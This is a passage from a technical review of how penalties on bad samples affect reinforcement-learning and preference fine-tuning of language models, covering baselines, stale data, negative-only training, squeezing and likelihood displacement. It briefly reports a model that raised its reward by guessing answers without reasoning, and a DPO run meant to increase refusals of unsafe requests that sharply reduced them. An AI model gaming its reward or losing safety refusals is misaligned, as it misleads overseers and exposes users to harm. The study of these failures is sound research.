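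There is also little evidence that a lower baseline is better than a taper. In Huo and colleagues' Countdown test, Asymmetric REINFORCE and the TOPR variant almost tied. Le Roux and colleagues, whose method tapers the penalty, got their best results with far more weight on bad samples than on good ones. This theory would rule out that mixture for an untapered penalty.

### The sign and size of the shift

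Later papers lower the baseline but write the shift with different signs, which makes their formulas easy to confuse. Arnal and colleagues subtract r̄ + δV from the reward and recommend a δV of about –0.1. Yao and colleagues subtract r̄ – β and Cao and colleagues subtract r̄ – δ, both with positive shifts.

Decugis and colleagues subtract r̄ + δ with δ = +0.01, which raises the baseline. They describe the method as a bias toward negative samples and attribute the value to Arnal and colleagues, whose method does the opposite. A developer who copied the formula would move into the range where the original runs collapsed.

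The recommended shift changes the weights only slightly. If half of the answers to a problem are right, mean subtraction gives right and wrong answers weights of +1 and –1, and the shift changes these to +1.1 and –0.9. As a side effect, when every answer to a problem is wrong, training makes those answers slightly more likely, because mean subtraction gives each a weight of zero and the shift raises it to +0.1.

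### The balance between rewards and penalties

Huo and colleagues reach the same threshold in a different way. They study the ratio ρ = q/p, where *p* is the total positive weight in the data and *q* is the total size of the negative weights. Because p − q equals r̄ − c, ρ is below 1 exactly when the baseline is below the average reward. Mean subtraction makes ρ equal to 1 for every prompt.

Their Theorem 4.3 distinguishes the following cases for a model with freely adjustable outputs.

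| Ratio ρ | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalties) | A stable equilibrium at the average of the good responses, if attainable |
| Between 0 and 1 | A stable equilibrium beyond that average, on the side away from the bad responses, if attainable |
| 1 | Endless drift, unless the good and bad averages coincide |
| Above 1 | No stable equilibrium |

When ρ is between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is at

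m* = m₊ + ρ/(1 – ρ) · (m₊ – m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the weighted averages of the good and bad responses. For a language model, these averages are lists of probabilities. In the three-response example with no baseline, m₊ is (2/3, 1/3, 0), m₋ is (0, 0, 1) and ρ is 1/6, so the target is (0.8, 0.4, –0.2), the impossible balance point found earlier. The positive weights are six times as large as the penalty, and the target is still not attainable.

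The condition fails for any response that appears in the data only as a failure, however small its penalty. Such a response has zero probability in m₊ and positive probability in m₋, so its target probability is negative. Even if A and B had ten times their weights, C's logit would still fall without bound. The probabilities of A and B would converge to 0.669 and 0.331, very close to the result of discarding C. Strong imitation can therefore nearly eliminate the penalty's effect on the other responses, but the loss still has no lower bound.

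By the same theorem, positive-only training also has no finite equilibrium if some responses never appear among the good samples. However, it pushes those missing responses down less as they become rarer.

When the ratio ρ is close to 1, the target lies very far beyond the average of the good responses. If half of the answers are right and the shift is the recommended –0.1, ρ is about 0.82 and the factor ρ/(1 – ρ) is 4.5, so the target lies beyond that average by 4.5 times the difference between the good and bad averages. A moderate displacement raised the reward in the artificial environments described earlier, but the theorem covers only stability.

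The total balance also doesn't show how the weights balance at individual tokens. Right and wrong answers to a problem often begin with the same words, so their opening tokens receive both positive and negative weights. Once a wrong answer diverges from every right answer in the data, its remaining tokens receive only negative weights, and the model has nothing to imitate in those contexts. Anything that keeps the model stable there must come from other contexts through shared parameters, and none of these theorems covers that effect. The case for outweighing the penalty in language models therefore depends more on experiments than on the theory.

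### Extra weight on good responses

A more selective option is to add a likelihood term for good responses only, which, unlike a lower baseline, does not teach the model to imitate its failures. In the signed objective, this term increases the positive weights, so it lowers ρ but leaves the response-by-response condition unchanged. That may not be enough, since in the earlier unlearning experiments gradient ascent still broke down when Zhang and colleagues added a loss on the data to be retained.

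Yao and colleagues multiplied the updates on high-reward responses by a larger factor, which they show amounts to a reweighted form of REINFORCE plus an imitation term that favors the better responses. On a large mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned higher rewards with this method than with GRPO, at a similar KL divergence from the original model. The comparison supports selective imitation, but it does not separate the effect of the added imitation from that of the other changes to the weighting.

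Preference training adds likelihood terms to keep the preferred response probable rather than to bound the loss. DPO's loss is already bounded below, but it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, a problem known as likelihood displacement. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response is less probable under the trained model than under the reference model.

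Let *u* and *v* be the log ratios of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO trains the model to increase the margin u – v. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from this margin, making it u – v – λ · max(0, –u), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *u* is –2 and *v* is –6, DPO's margin is +4, although both responses have become less probable. With a λ of 5, DPO-Positive's margin is –6, so training pushes strongly to raise the preferred response's probability back toward its reference level.

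A large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability can still outweigh the penalty. With a λ of 5, it must fall more than six times as far as the preferred response's. Pal and colleagues reported better results than with DPO on a range of tasks. These results support adding imitation to a loss that already has a floor, but they provide little evidence on whether imitation can replace the floor.

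### A pull toward an earlier model

Developers can also hold the model near a reference policy, such as the model before training or the version that produced the data. Whether this restores a lower bound on the loss depends on how fast the pull toward the reference grows as the model moves away from it.

KL(π‖π_ref), a common regularizer in training on human feedback, is the weakest kind in this respect. It averages log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, so a response that the model no longer produces contributes almost nothing. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, this divergence is at most log 3, about 1.1. As a separate term in the loss, it cannot offset a penalty that lowers the loss without limit.

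KL(μ‖π), the divergence in Le Roux and colleagues' decomposition, grows without limit as the model's probability of a response in the data approaches zero. Yao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by β is the same as adding β times the supervised fine-tuning loss on every sampled response. With many samples, this added term approximates β · KL(μ‖π) plus a constant. The added term and the penalty both grow in proportion to surprisal, so the added term outweighs the penalty only if its coefficient is large enough.

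A squared penalty grows faster than the negative-weight term, so it keeps the loss bounded below without removing the negative signal. The method that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used for its Kimi models adds β/2 times the average of (log(π/π_old))² to the signed objective, where π_old is the model that produced the data. For a sample with a weight of –0.5 and a β of 0.1, the combined terms reach their minimum when log(π/π_old) is –0.5/0.1, or –5, which corresponds to a 148-fold reduction in probability. Reducing the probability further would raise the loss.

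However, the pull also holds back good responses. Its effect also depends on response length, because a 200-token response reaches a log-ratio of –5 once its average token has lost about 2.5% of its probability. A large β may therefore stop useful learning early, while a small one allows extreme changes.

The squared form also has a theoretical connection to REINFORCE. Yao and colleagues aim to raise expected reward while staying close to the current model, π_old. For the ideal solution, *r* – τ · log(π/π_old) has the same value for every response to a prompt, where τ sets the strength of the pull toward π_old. Their loss squares the difference in this value between pairs of responses. The first gradient step on that loss, taken when π still equals π_old, is REINFORCE with mean subtraction, up to a constant factor.

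The squared loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient matches that of REINFORCE only at the starting point. If training continues on the same answers, the squared loss begins to resist large changes, whereas REINFORCE keeps applying the original weights. This derivation makes no assumption about which model produced the answers, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee improvement or convergence.

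Cao and colleagues analyze a closely related method that subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from each reward and then subtracts the group mean. As a bad response becomes less probable, this adjustment raises its weight until it is no longer negative. The updates minimize the variance of the adjusted rewards, and a variance cannot fall below zero. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, each response's probability at the minimum is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β).

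For rewards of +2, +1 and –0.5, equal reference probabilities and a β of 1, responses A, B and C have final probabilities of 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057. With a β of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. C's reward affects its final probability in both cases, and the solution requires only finite logits. C's probability never reaches zero, so the developer has to choose how much of this bad response to tolerate.

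Huo and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting where all forces are linear, any amount of such a pull restores a stable equilibrium when rewards and penalties balance. When the penalties dominate, the pull must be stronger than q – p. A pull strength that works for one mixture of good and bad samples may therefore fail for another, and the balance can change during training.

### The lower baseline as pessimism

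The analysis by Cao and colleagues gives another reason to lower the baseline. A model that learns from a fixed dataset may overestimate the value of responses that rarely appear in the data. The standard remedy, called pessimism, is to prefer responses whose value the data support.

They show that, under certain conditions, combining the KL adjustment with a lower baseline is equivalent to a game against an adversary. From the reward functions that fit the data, the adversary chooses one that makes the model look as bad as possible. The model then maximizes its reward under that choice. A response far from the data does badly in this game because the adversary has more freedom to assign it a low value.

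With the shift, the guarantee no longer requires data that cover every policy the model might learn, including bad ones. Theorem 5 limits how far the trained model can fall short of any one policy that the data cover well, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of prompts.

The required shift also shrinks as the data grow. With *n* prompts and *m* answers per prompt, the proof uses a shift of (m – 1)/(2m√n), which is about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers each. That is far smaller than the 0.1 of Arnal and colleagues, although the constants in such a proof are a poor guide to what works in practice. The theorem assumes that the model's action fully determines the next state, which is true when a model appends a token to a text but not when an agent's tools return unpredictable results.

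Cao and colleagues note that their analysis depends on the KL adjustment, which the main version of Asymmetric REINFORCE lacks. Without that adjustment, the optimal policy is generally not a stationary point of the update, so training would move away from it. The pessimism result therefore supports combining a lower baseline with a pull toward a reference policy, but it does not explain why the lower baseline alone stabilized the runs on MATH.

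## The case for penalizing only fresh samples

Some researchers attribute the problem to stale data rather than to negative weights. A model trained only on its own latest answers is seldom penalized for a response it has almost stopped producing, so they recommend continually drawing new samples. The argument holds on average, but training only on fresh mistakes has still failed in some models.

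### Why fresh samples limit the penalty

A model's expected reward is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all possible responses. This is an average of the rewards, so if they are +1 and –1, it stays between –1 and +1 whatever the logits are. The signed objective has no such limit, because it multiplies the reward by log π instead of π.

The expected reward and the reward-weighted log-likelihood still have the same gradient when the samples are fresh. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient of the expected reward is the sum of π · r · ∇log π over all responses, which is the average of r · ∇log π over responses drawn from the current model.

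Suppose a wrong answer has a reward of –1 and its probability has fallen to 0.001. Moving all of that probability to correct answers with a reward of +1 would raise the expected reward by only 0.002. If training draws eight fresh samples per prompt, the wrong answer appears in about one group in 125. When it appears, the penalty pushes its logit down with almost full strength, 0.999, but the average push over all samples is only about 0.001. A fixed dataset from an earlier model that gave this answer 10% of the time still contains it at that rate, so the average push is about 0.1, a hundred times as large.

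Le Roux and colleagues, who saw training with the plain objective collapse on old answers, give the same reason in a footnote for why on-policy REINFORCE avoids the problem. Fresh sampling acts like the taper in their method, TOPR, but it applies the penalty less often instead of weakening it. Once a response is less probable than it was when the data were collected, the average push under both methods is proportional to its current probability, π.

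The protection applies to kinds of mistakes more than to exact texts. A typical 200-token answer is so improbable that the model will hardly ever write it twice, and training penalizes it at full strength the one time it appears. But as the model makes that kind of mistake less often, in any wording, training also penalizes it less often.

Training on a bounded objective can still fail, because noisy updates can drive the expected reward down toward –1. But the bounded objective gets worse when the model's answers do, whereas the signed objective on old data can keep improving while the model deteriorates.

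### How clipping covers slightly old samples

PPO and GRPO use each batch for several updates, so all but the first update train on slightly old samples. For a token with a negative advantage *A*, their clipped loss is

|A| · max(π/π_old, 1 – ε),

where π_old is the token's probability under the model that wrote the answer. Once the ratio π/π_old falls below 1 – ε, the loss is flat and its gradient is zero. With an ε of 0.2, training pushes a token with a probability of 0.5 down to about 0.4 and then leaves it alone until a new batch arrives. The loss on one batch therefore has a floor. If no step overshoots, reducing a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 takes at least 21 batches, and the mistake has to appear again in each of them.

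Le Roux and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the model has no incentive to go below the limit and can learn little from each batch. The model can still go past the limit, though. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping can't restrain that step, however large it is. Clipping also removes only the sample's own gradient, so updates on other samples can lower the token's probability further. The ratio has no cap when a token in a wrong answer becomes more probable, so if the token's probability triples, its penalty does too.

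The exact limit seems to matter less than the supply of new answers. Yao and colleagues widened the permitted range of the ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 for a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Training became faster and stayed stable, even when the sampling model received new weights only every 16 steps and its answers lagged by a further eight. Training became less stable only in a stress test where the initial model had written all the answers, though learning was still faster.

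### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, reach almost the same update from supervised learning. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), treats wrong answers as data to fit instead of text to suppress. It uses the fact that a model's answers to a question are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If a share *p* is right, then

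π_old = p · π⁺ + (1 – p) · π⁻,

where π⁺ is the distribution of the right answers and π⁻ that of the wrong ones. The model in training, π_θ, is supposed to become π⁺. Replacing π⁺ with π_θ and solving for the other part defines an implicit negative policy:

π⁻_θ = (π_old – p · π_θ) / (1 – p).

NFT raises the likelihood of the wrong answers under this implicit policy, which lowers their probability under π_θ. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right and one particular wrong answer has a probability of 0.4. At the start, the implicit policy also gives that answer a probability of 0.4. If π_θ stops producing it, the implicit probability rises to its maximum of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which is the answer's actual share of the wrong answers.

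This gives the loss a floor. The loss on a wrong answer is

–log[(1 – p · π_θ/π_old) / (1 – p)],

which is zero at the start and falls to log(1 – p) as the answer's probability goes to zero. The floor is –0.51 when 40% of the answers are right and –2.3 when 90% are. In the other direction, the loss grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1/p, so a wrong answer that becomes more probable can trigger an extreme penalty. Chen and colleagues found that very strong penalties of this kind lowered accuracy, and they cap them. They also apply the formula to each token separately, which leaves a floor of the same form for every token.

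The table compares the size of the push on a token's log-probability, as a multiple of |A|, when half the answers are right. The NFT row uses the default cap.

| Ratio π/π_old | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain signed objective | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, ε = 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| NFT | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

At a ratio of 1, where the data are fresh, all three match. Chen and colleagues prove this equivalence for NFT and GRPO in their Proposition 4.2. If NFT multiplies the loss on each question by 1 – p, right answers get a weight of 1 – p and wrong ones –p, exactly as in mean subtraction. A multiplier of √((1 – p)/p) reproduces the version of GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation. A loss with a floor and a loss without one can therefore produce the same update on fresh data. They differ only as the data age, which is good evidence that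 the missing floor is a problem with old samples.

Their Theorem 3.1 is less secure. It states that with unlimited data and capacity, training on wrong answers alone leads to π⁺, the original mixture of right answers. The proof assumes that the implicit policy is a proper probability distribution, but the loss doesn't enforce this for right answers. If the model has two right answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it can put all its probability on the first and still reach the minimum, because the loss covers only wrong answers. In practice, NFT fixes this problem by also training on the right answers.

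Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.7% over six mathematics benchmarks when trained with NFT, 49.5% with GRPO, 51.2% with DAPO (a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong) and 48.3% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B reached 59.2% with NFT, 59.9% with DAPO and 52.8% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning weighted all questions equally, while NFT gave hard questions more weight, which Chen and colleagues found improves results by itself. Part of the gap between these two methods may therefore not come from negative samples.

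### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models only on their own wrong answers. They sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One run trained only on the correct answers, with a weight of +1, and another only on the incorrect ones, with a weight of −1. The PPO and GRPO runs trained on both.

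Training used each batch of 1,024 problems for several updates, and the one-sided runs used the usual clipping at 0.2. The negative-only run therefore tested a clipped penalty on nearly fresh samples, not the bare signed objective.

The table shows Pass@k in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set. Weighted-REINFORCE uses all the answers but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1.

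| Method | k = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Penalties alone, without directly reinforcing correct answers, raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO. With 256 attempts, the negative-only model solved as many problems as the base model. The positive-only model was already behind the base model at four attempts and was almost six points below it at 256.

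The two smaller benchmarks show a similar pattern.

| Method | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect answers only | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

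The negative-only model's lead over the base model on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts is only two problems out of 30. The MATH results are stronger evidence.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. On test problems, entropy stayed close to the base model's level under negative-only training, fell quickly under positive-only training, and declined more gradually under PPO and GRPO. This fits the Pass@k results.

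The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering (its thinking mode) or answer directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Trained only on incorrect answers, it reached a Pass@1 of 94.0% and a Pass@64 of 98.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% with GRPO. Positive-only training did not improve the model and lowered its Pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The thinking mode scored 94.5% and 97.8% without any of this training, so the penalties probably brought out an ability that the model already had.

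### The token-level explanation

To explain these results, Zhu and colleagues calculate how a penalty changes token logits. Their analysis uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm. Penalizing a token with probability π then lowers its logit in proportion to π(1 – π) and raises each other token's logit in proportion to π times that other token's probability.

They conclude that the penalty barely affects tokens the model gives high probability, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, because 1 – π is close to zero. The freed probability goes mainly to alternatives that were already fairly likely. Updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. An entropy bonus, the usual way to preserve diversity, lacks these properties because it lowers the probability of confident tokens and can raise that of absurd ones.

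Only the automatic stop depends on fresh samples, since the plain penalty on old data also contains the factor 1 – π and spreads the freed probability in the same proportions. The analysis understates the penalty on rare tokens. The actual training loss divides each token's probability by its value under the model that wrote the answer, which cancels the leading π in π(1 – π). A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99, not 0.0099.

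Another part of the explanation is that positive-only and negative-only training differ only by a fixed baseline of 1, which has no effect on the average update when training is strictly on-policy. Suppose a model gives two right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Both kinds of training then change the three logits, on average, in proportion to +0.18, +0.06 and –0.24.

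That penalties alone can match the usual algorithms at Pass@1 is therefore less surprising than it seems. The difference in diversity needs another explanation, and sampling noise is a likely one. With eight answers per problem, positive-only training reinforces whichever right answers happen to appear and lowers the probability of equally good ones that do not, and these chance effects accumulate. Reusing each batch, clipping, and dividing the loss by answer length also break the exact equality. Zhu and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

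### Long runs and other models

Zhu and colleagues report that negative-only training, even with fresh samples, led to a noticeable decline after hundreds of gradient steps. They did not see this decline with Weighted-REINFORCE. They suggest that long runs may need some reinforcement of correct answers and that negative-only training could serve as a warm-up.

Penalties still dominate in Weighted-REINFORCE because the reward for correct answers is small. If a model is right 63% of the time, the correct answers supply about 15% of the total weight. That is within the 10% to 20% range that worked best for TOPR on old data.

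Zhu and colleagues use two models, both from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical reasoning even before this kind of training. A penalty can only shift probability to alternatives the model already has, so they expect the method to depend on those alternatives being good.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the one-sided training on three models and compared it with DAPO. The results varied widely.

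| Model | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Reward rose, but less than with both | Reward rose, but less than with both; Pass@32 only on par with DAPO |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning deteriorated | Reasoning deteriorated |

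Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled output to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become common. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only stale data cause trouble, because the model wrote its own training answers throughout. The bound on the expected reward does not rule out this kind of failure, since it limits what a penalty can gain but not the damage a noisy update can do.

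In a further test on the Qwen2.5 model, they varied the weights of correct and incorrect answers. The ratio between the weights mattered more than their absolute size, and weighting correct answers half as heavily as incorrect ones gave the best validation results. This ratio also emphasizes penalties, though far less than Weighted-REINFORCE does. All three models derive from Qwen, including the DeepSeek one, so these experiments don't show how negative-only training affects other families.

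### How stale the data may be

Large training runs are often asynchronous. Some machines generate answers while others update the model, so neither group has to wait, but the answers come from a version of the model that is several updates old. This lag weakens the protection that fresh samples provide.

*GAC* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH using GRPO with different lags. Training was stable without a lag, but it collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8 steps, around step 150 with a lag of 16, and around step 130 with a lag of 32. The runs with lags of 16 and 32 never recovered.

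A fixed limit on the lag would still be misleading, because eight large updates change the model more than eight small ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronizations, when the sampling model receives the latest weights. With Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number. If a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is just stable when synchronizing every 16 updates, the limit would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ by this rule when synchronizing every 64.

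Lowering the learning rate can also merely postpone a collapse. Among the runs that failed, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before failure was roughly constant for each Llama model, whatever the synchronization interval, so halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before failure. Song and colleagues therefore warn that a long period of rising reward does not prove stability. The same relationship held for the larger Qwen3-8B, with a different constant, but they tested that model at only one interval, 16 updates.

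The paper derives part of this pattern from theory. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the error that old samples introduce into the update is at most proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the last synchronization, and it returns to zero at each synchronization. A collapse requires the error to keep pushing the model in the same direction from one synchronization cycle to the next. The paper assumes this persistence in its model of the process but does not prove it.

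These runs collapsed despite GRPO's clipping, so a lower bound on the loss for each batch is not enough when the data are too old. The runs used both positive and negative samples, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed to the collapse.

Staleness harms training even when it does not cause collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that early learning slows as developers admit older answers. It divides an answer's age into the updates that occur while the model is writing it and the updates that occur while the finished answer waits in a pool. Long answers are therefore partly stale before training can use them. Controlling staleness on this basis improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks compared with unfiltered asynchronous training and kept the time savings.

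## Where the probability goes when a bad sample is pushed down

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so penalizing a bad response must make others more likely, but the penalty does not specify which ones. Zhu and colleagues expect the probability to go mainly to plausible alternatives, which helps if those alternatives are good. Other researchers have found that it often goes to the responses that were already most likely, and that good responses can lose probability along with the bad one.

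### An example with a filler response

The numbers in this example are invented. A prompt has three possible responses: a good one with probability 0.3, a bad one with probability 0.3, and a filler, such as "That is an interesting question", with probability 0.4. Each has its own logit. Training penalizes only the bad response, with a weight of –1 and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps | Good | Filler | Bad |
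|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00003 |

The good response gains probability at first and peaks at about 0.35, but the filler gains faster. After about 240 steps the good response is back at 0.30, and it then declines toward zero, although training never penalized it.

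This happens because each step raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's probability. The filler's logit therefore rises faster than the good response's, which widens the gap between them and makes the next step even more uneven. If the two had split the freed probability in proportion to their initial shares, the good response would have ended at 0.43.

The loss curve doesn't show which response gains the probability. If the good response had started at 0.4 and the filler at 0.3, the good response would have ended up with all the probability, and the loss curve would have been the same. A small reward for the good response, with a weight of +0.125, would also be enough for it to overtake the filler.

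The softmax gradient also shows which responses gain at any given moment. In a small step, another response gains probability if its current probability is above

Σπₖ² – π_b(1 – π_b),

where π_b is the probability of the bad response and the sum runs over all the others. At the start of the example this threshold is 0.04, so both other responses gain. By step 200 it has risen to 0.49, and the good response, at 0.33, is losing.

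If the bad response has at least half of the total probability, the threshold is never above zero and every alternative gains probability. Now suppose the bad response has fallen to 0.001, with the good response at 0.4285 and the filler at 0.5705. Another full-strength penalty still raises the filler's probability, but about 96% of that gain now comes from the good response.

### The squeezing effect

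Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that a gradient step against one class always lowers that class's probability and raises that of the most probable other class. The effect on the remaining classes depends on the distribution. If all classes start out equally probable, the others share the gain equally. If one class dominates, as is common in a pretrained language model, almost all the remaining classes lose probability.

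The effect is worst when the penalized response was already improbable. Its probability can't fall by much, but the gradient on its logit is close to its maximum, so most of the leading response's gain has to come from other responses. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO on a fixed dataset often makes even the preferred responses less probable. Other models or people wrote many of the responses in these datasets, so the model being trained may assign a low probability to both responses in a pair.

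Researchers tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and of several other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and random strings of words. During DPO, nearly all of these probabilities eventually fell.

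Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred response to find where the probability had gone. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from –113 to –63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself from –130 to –90. The DPO result shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, though not necessarily on good tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

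Two other results support the proposed cause. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes the initial distribution more concentrated, made the probabilities decline faster. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses first, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one, according to ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The probabilities of the other tracked responses also declined more slowly. This experiment changed the suspected cause directly, although the additional training text may have helped in other ways.

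*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead proposes shrinking the update on rejected responses that are already very improbable. DPO already weakens the update once it has separated a pair, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that this is often not enough for easy negatives, the rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the preferred ones.

### Likelihood displacement

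Squeezing cannot explain every fall in the probability of good responses. If each logit could be adjusted independently, rewarding one token and equally penalizing another in the same context would change only those two logits, so the rewarded token's probability would have to rise. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that in real models the rewarded token can lose almost all of its probability.

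The experiments used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with a single-token answer. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt, and this was repeated with ten different prompts. The table shows the largest average fall during training for some of the pairs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
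|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the probability goes to responses of similar quality, as in the last row, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. In a catastrophic case, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" could make it say "Yes".

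The explanation lies in how a network computes logits. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, called an unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of the two lists. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction.

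Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, –1) for "Never" and (–1, 1) for "Yes", which are again invented numbers. The difference between the first two is (–0.2, 1). A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by –0.2, of "Never" by –1.24 and of "Yes" by +1.2, each times the step size. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. Subtracting the unembeddings of two similar tokens cancels most of what they share, which leaves a direction that may have little to do with "No". Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which favors the preferred token, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two effects.

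For longer responses, similar hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarize this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response and H⁻ the same for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ – ‖H⁺‖²,

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of H⁺. A high score means that a push against the rejected response also hits the preferred one. The formula simplifies the theory by setting a set of coefficients to 1, which the researchers justify by showing that most of them are positive in practice.

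They then trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when it was low. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the losses. The raw score tends to be higher for pairs with a long rejected response, because nearly all the inner products are positive, so the researchers divided by length when they used it to filter data.

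### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most striking case of displacement comes from the same study, in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A separate model labeled which responses were refusals, and the researchers treated refusals as preferred. If both responses or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

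| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and training favored one refusal over the other. As with "No" and "Never", the probability of both fell and the probability of compliant answers rose.

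When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Less training would not by itself explain an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the drop returned when they kept more. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

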